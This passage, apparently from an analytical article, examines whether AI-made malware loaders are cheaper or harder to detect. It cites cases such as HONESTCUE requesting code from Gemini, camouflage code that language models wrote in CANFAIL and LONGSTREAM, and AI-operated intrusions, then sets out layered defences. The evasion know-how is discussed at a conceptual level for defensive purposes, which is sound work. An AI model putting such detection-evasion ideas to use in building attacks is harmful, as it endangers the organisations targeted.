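People still do some of the work. Somebody had to set up exploit_agent and pay for or steal access to the models. A Russian comment in one of its files described it as a pilot. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, which looks like a human choice. If "full automation" means everything from choosing a victim to collecting the money, exploit_agent doesn't disprove BI.ZONE's conclusion. It is also consistent with the finding that novices gain less than experts, because building a system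 like this takes considerable skill.

BI.ZONE's results for uncensored models may become outdated sooner. They cover models available in the first half of 2026, and newer ones could easily perform differently.

This progress doesn't depend on better loaders. The automated attacks Google describes start with unpatched software or stolen credentials, so they don't need an employee to open an attachment. If attackers shift to these methods, AI-operated attacks could grow quickly while AI-made loaders of the kind BI.ZONE reported become less important.

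### Are new versions cheaper?

AI makes it quicker to produce a new version of a malicious program. Positive Technologies says that generating malicious code with AI has become normal practice in two years, and that criminals also want to use models to rewrite old malware, including public or leaked code. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* says that AI has sped up the development of polymorphic malware, which changes its appearance from copy to copy.

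HONESTCUE, the experimental downloader that requests code from Gemini, is an example of how malware can be revised quickly. Google Threat Intelligence Group found many slightly different samples that a single account had uploaded to VirusTotal, possibly to check whether antivirus products caught them. Google suspects that one developer or a small group with modest technical skill is behind them. But a programmer could make such small changes without AI, so the samples don't show how much time the model saved.

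The main objection is that new versions of loaders were already cheap. At PowerLoader's prices, an initial build and weekly rebuilds for a year would cost about $1,120. That is far less than a typical ransom demand, so a free AI-made loader would save a ransomware group very little, even if the model got everything right on the first attempt.

An attacker who wants a different loader for every recipient probably doesn't need AI, because automatic tools, once running, can make each extra copy for next to nothing. No one would order a separate rebuild for each of the 7,000 emails in Rezet's mailing records, which would cost $140,000 at $20 each. By 1990, virus writers had programs that altered their own appearance with each infection, and criminals have long used automatic tools to compress, encrypt and repackage the same malware. Fluffy Wolf's PureCrypter is a modern example.

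A model can rewrite the program differently or in another programming language, which simple repackaging can't do. A programmer would need hours or days to do this by hand, so this is probably where AI saves the most time. It saves less if the new version doesn't work and someone has to find out why.

Criminals disagree about how good AI-made malware is. BI.ZONE found advertisements for AI-made programs that looked complex but did little, and says some developers now avoid AI and advertise their code as human-written. Sophos found forum members worrying that AI would take work away from people who write malware and scripts. AI-made malware could take their customers even if it is worse, as long as it is cheaper.

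Advertisements are poor evidence of what AI adds to malware. In April 2026 the administrator of a criminal forum posted about a program for disguising malware and claimed to have improved it with Claude Code. The post was worded almost identically to one on X from the day before, which linked to a public code repository. Sophos didn't test the program, and warns that sellers use the AI label as marketing. For example, one seller presented Cobalt Strike, an established attack tool, as new partly because it could connect to Claude.

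### Does fresh code escape detection?

The simplest signature is a fingerprint of an entire file, so changing a single character defeats it. Better signatures look for a distinctive piece of code that is likely to survive small changes. If an attacker only repackages a loader, a scanner may recognise the packaging, or the old program once it unpacks itself. A loader that a model writes from scratch may contain neither familiar packaging nor old code. The claim is therefore right about signatures in the narrow sense, at least until somebody finds a sample of the loader.

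Some attackers want this benefit. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that hackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain harmless code that Google thinks a language model wrote as camouflage. Comments in CANFAIL mark the blocks that the program doesn't use, and LONGSTREAM checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. LONGSTREAM is a downloader, so it is another AI-assisted loader, like DeepLoad and GREYVIBE's.

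This shows what the attackers were trying to do, but not that it worked. Camouflage can also make malware easier to detect. Hardly any legitimate program needs to check daylight saving time 32 times, so a defender could write a rule for that. The comments in CANFAIL are an even more obvious sign.

AI-written code may also vary less than attackers hope. Positive Technologies points out that models tend to give similar answers when many people ask the same thing, so passwords from language models follow a common pattern. If many attackers ask the same model for a loader, the programs will probably share some features too, and antivirus companies can look for them.

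A loader that differs for every victim is a harder problem for defenders. Companies warn each other about new malware by sharing its features, but a warning that identifies only one victim's file won't help if nobody else receives that file. Warnings can still help if they describe something the attacker reused, such as the command-and-control server or the way the loader starts the payload.

To report a 250% rise, BI.ZONE's analysts had to recognise BlackHawk in one attack after another, which suggests that it didn't change that much. If BlackHawk was itself AI-made, its code didn't vary enough to prevent them from recognising it. If separate AI-made loaders delivered it, those loaders may have varied a great deal, but the analysts could still identify BlackHawk.

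According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, HONESTCUE runs the next program in the computer's memory, which leaves no payload file on the disk for a scanner to examine. Google thinks the design is meant to undermine both scanning and traditional network monitoring. But the malware depends on Gemini, an outside service, and a company can block that connection. The traffic can also look suspicious, for example when an accountant's computer suddenly sends programming questions to an AI provider. Positive Technologies says that malware with AI built in is still extremely rare, and recommends that companies control which AI services their computers can contact.

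The automated attack systems of late 2026 don't seem especially stealthy either. Markovic quotes Google's view that they "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Google expects them to become stealthier as the models improve.

### What still works against an unfamiliar loader?

A loader that no antivirus product has encountered before still has to reach a computer, start, get its payload and run it. Defenders can interrupt any of these steps without knowing who or what wrote the code.

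| Step of the attack | Measure | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Mail filtering | Links to trusted sites |
| The recipient opens the file | Limits on scripts and unknown programs | Programs that the company already allows |
| The loader runs | Behavioural detection | Actions that resemble normal work |
| The loader contacts its server | Blocking of outgoing connections | A payload already inside the loader, or traffic through a popular service |
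| The payload runs | Quick isolation of the computer | Data and passwords that have already left |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has long recommended this layered approach in its malware guidance, which tells organisations to assume that some malware will get in. If four measures each stopped 70% of attacks and failed independently, fewer than one attack in a hundred would get past all of them. The true figure would be higher because real measures sometimes fail together, for example when an attacker uses a program that every layer allows.

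**Mail filtering.** A filter can reject types of attachment that a company has no reason to receive, such as archives containing scripts, even if it doesn't recognise the script. Many filters also open attachments in a sandbox, but Silent Werewolf's decoy downloads show that a file that does nothing suspicious there may still be unsafe. Fluffy Wolf got its archives past some filters by using links to GitHub. ClickFix, the fake-error trick used in DeepLoad attacks, may not involve email.

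**Limits on scripts and unknown programs** are probably the best defence against fresh code. Signature-based antivirus software blocks only programs on its list of known malware, so attackers benefit from using new code. Application control lets only approved programs run, so it blocks every new loader. The Australian government has long included application control in the Essential Eight, its list of basic security measures, along with restrictions on macros, the small programs inside office documents.

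Application control is troublesome because staff keep needing software that isn't on the approved list. It is also less effective against scripts, since the program that runs them comes with Windows and is usually approved. A company therefore has to restrict scripts separately. It can start with accountants, most of whom never need to run scripts, and leave system administrators until later.

Security software can use behavioural detection to look for a suspicious sequence of actions, such as a fake invoice starting a script that downloads and runs a program. A rewritten loader still has to perform most of those actions. However, legitimate updaters also download and run programs, so a strict rule will raise false alarms.

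Check Point Research raises a more serious doubt, that commands from an AI resemble a skilled person's work closely enough to get past current behavioural controls. All of the AI-run operations in its May digest came to light through attackers' mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, rather than the victims' own defences. That is worrying, but cases from exposed servers and AI companies' logs are bound to leave out attacks that a victim's software quietly stopped. These are also intrusions in which a model gives the commands. An AI-made loader in an ordinary phishing attack has fewer ways to blend in, because it has to perform a few revealing actions within a short time.

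Blocking outgoing connections can stop a loader from reaching its server and fetching the payload. A firewall can block known malicious addresses, and a stricter one can block newly registered or uncategorised sites. This won't stop a loader that contains its payload, although most payloads then need their own connection to send stolen data or receive commands. Popular services are harder to block. BlackReaperRAT reads its commands from Telegram, and HONESTCUE's developer kept payloads on the chat service Discord. A company can block Telegram and Discord if it doesn't use them.

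**Quick isolation.** Once a payload is running, the most urgent task is to disconnect the computer from the network so that the attacker can't reach others. Security software can do this automatically, and speed matters more when AI agents can run a whole campaign in an afternoon. ITPro quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that criminals will gravitate to attacks "that are faster than we can respond to."

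BI.ZONE recommends that defenders adopt AI too, including its own assistant, Cubi. AI may well help analysts sort through alerts, but a rule that disconnects a computer when a document starts downloading programs doesn't need a language model.

After isolating an infected computer, the company still has to change any passwords the attacker may have taken, check USB drives, and make sure the malware has no way to restart. The DeepLoad attacks showed that the thieves may already have passwords by then, and that a computer that seems clean can become infected again. To protect against ransomware, the company also needs backups that the attacker can't reach.

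Sophos recommends prompt patching, multi-factor authentication (which requires proof of identity besides the password) and passkeys, which replace passwords. These measures make stolen passwords less useful and leave the attacker fewer ways to spread, but they won't stop someone from opening a malicious attachment.

Many companies still neglect such basics. Positive Technologies found problems with password policy in 97% of its security tests of Russian companies, and outdated software with known flaws on internet-facing systems in 80%. It thinks updating software promptly, using strong credentials, dividing the network into separate parts and detecting threats on individual computers could have closed the holes that the attacker used in the Mexican case. Positive Technologies sells security products, so it has an interest in such findings, though advice to update software and use strong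 passwords does little to promote those products.
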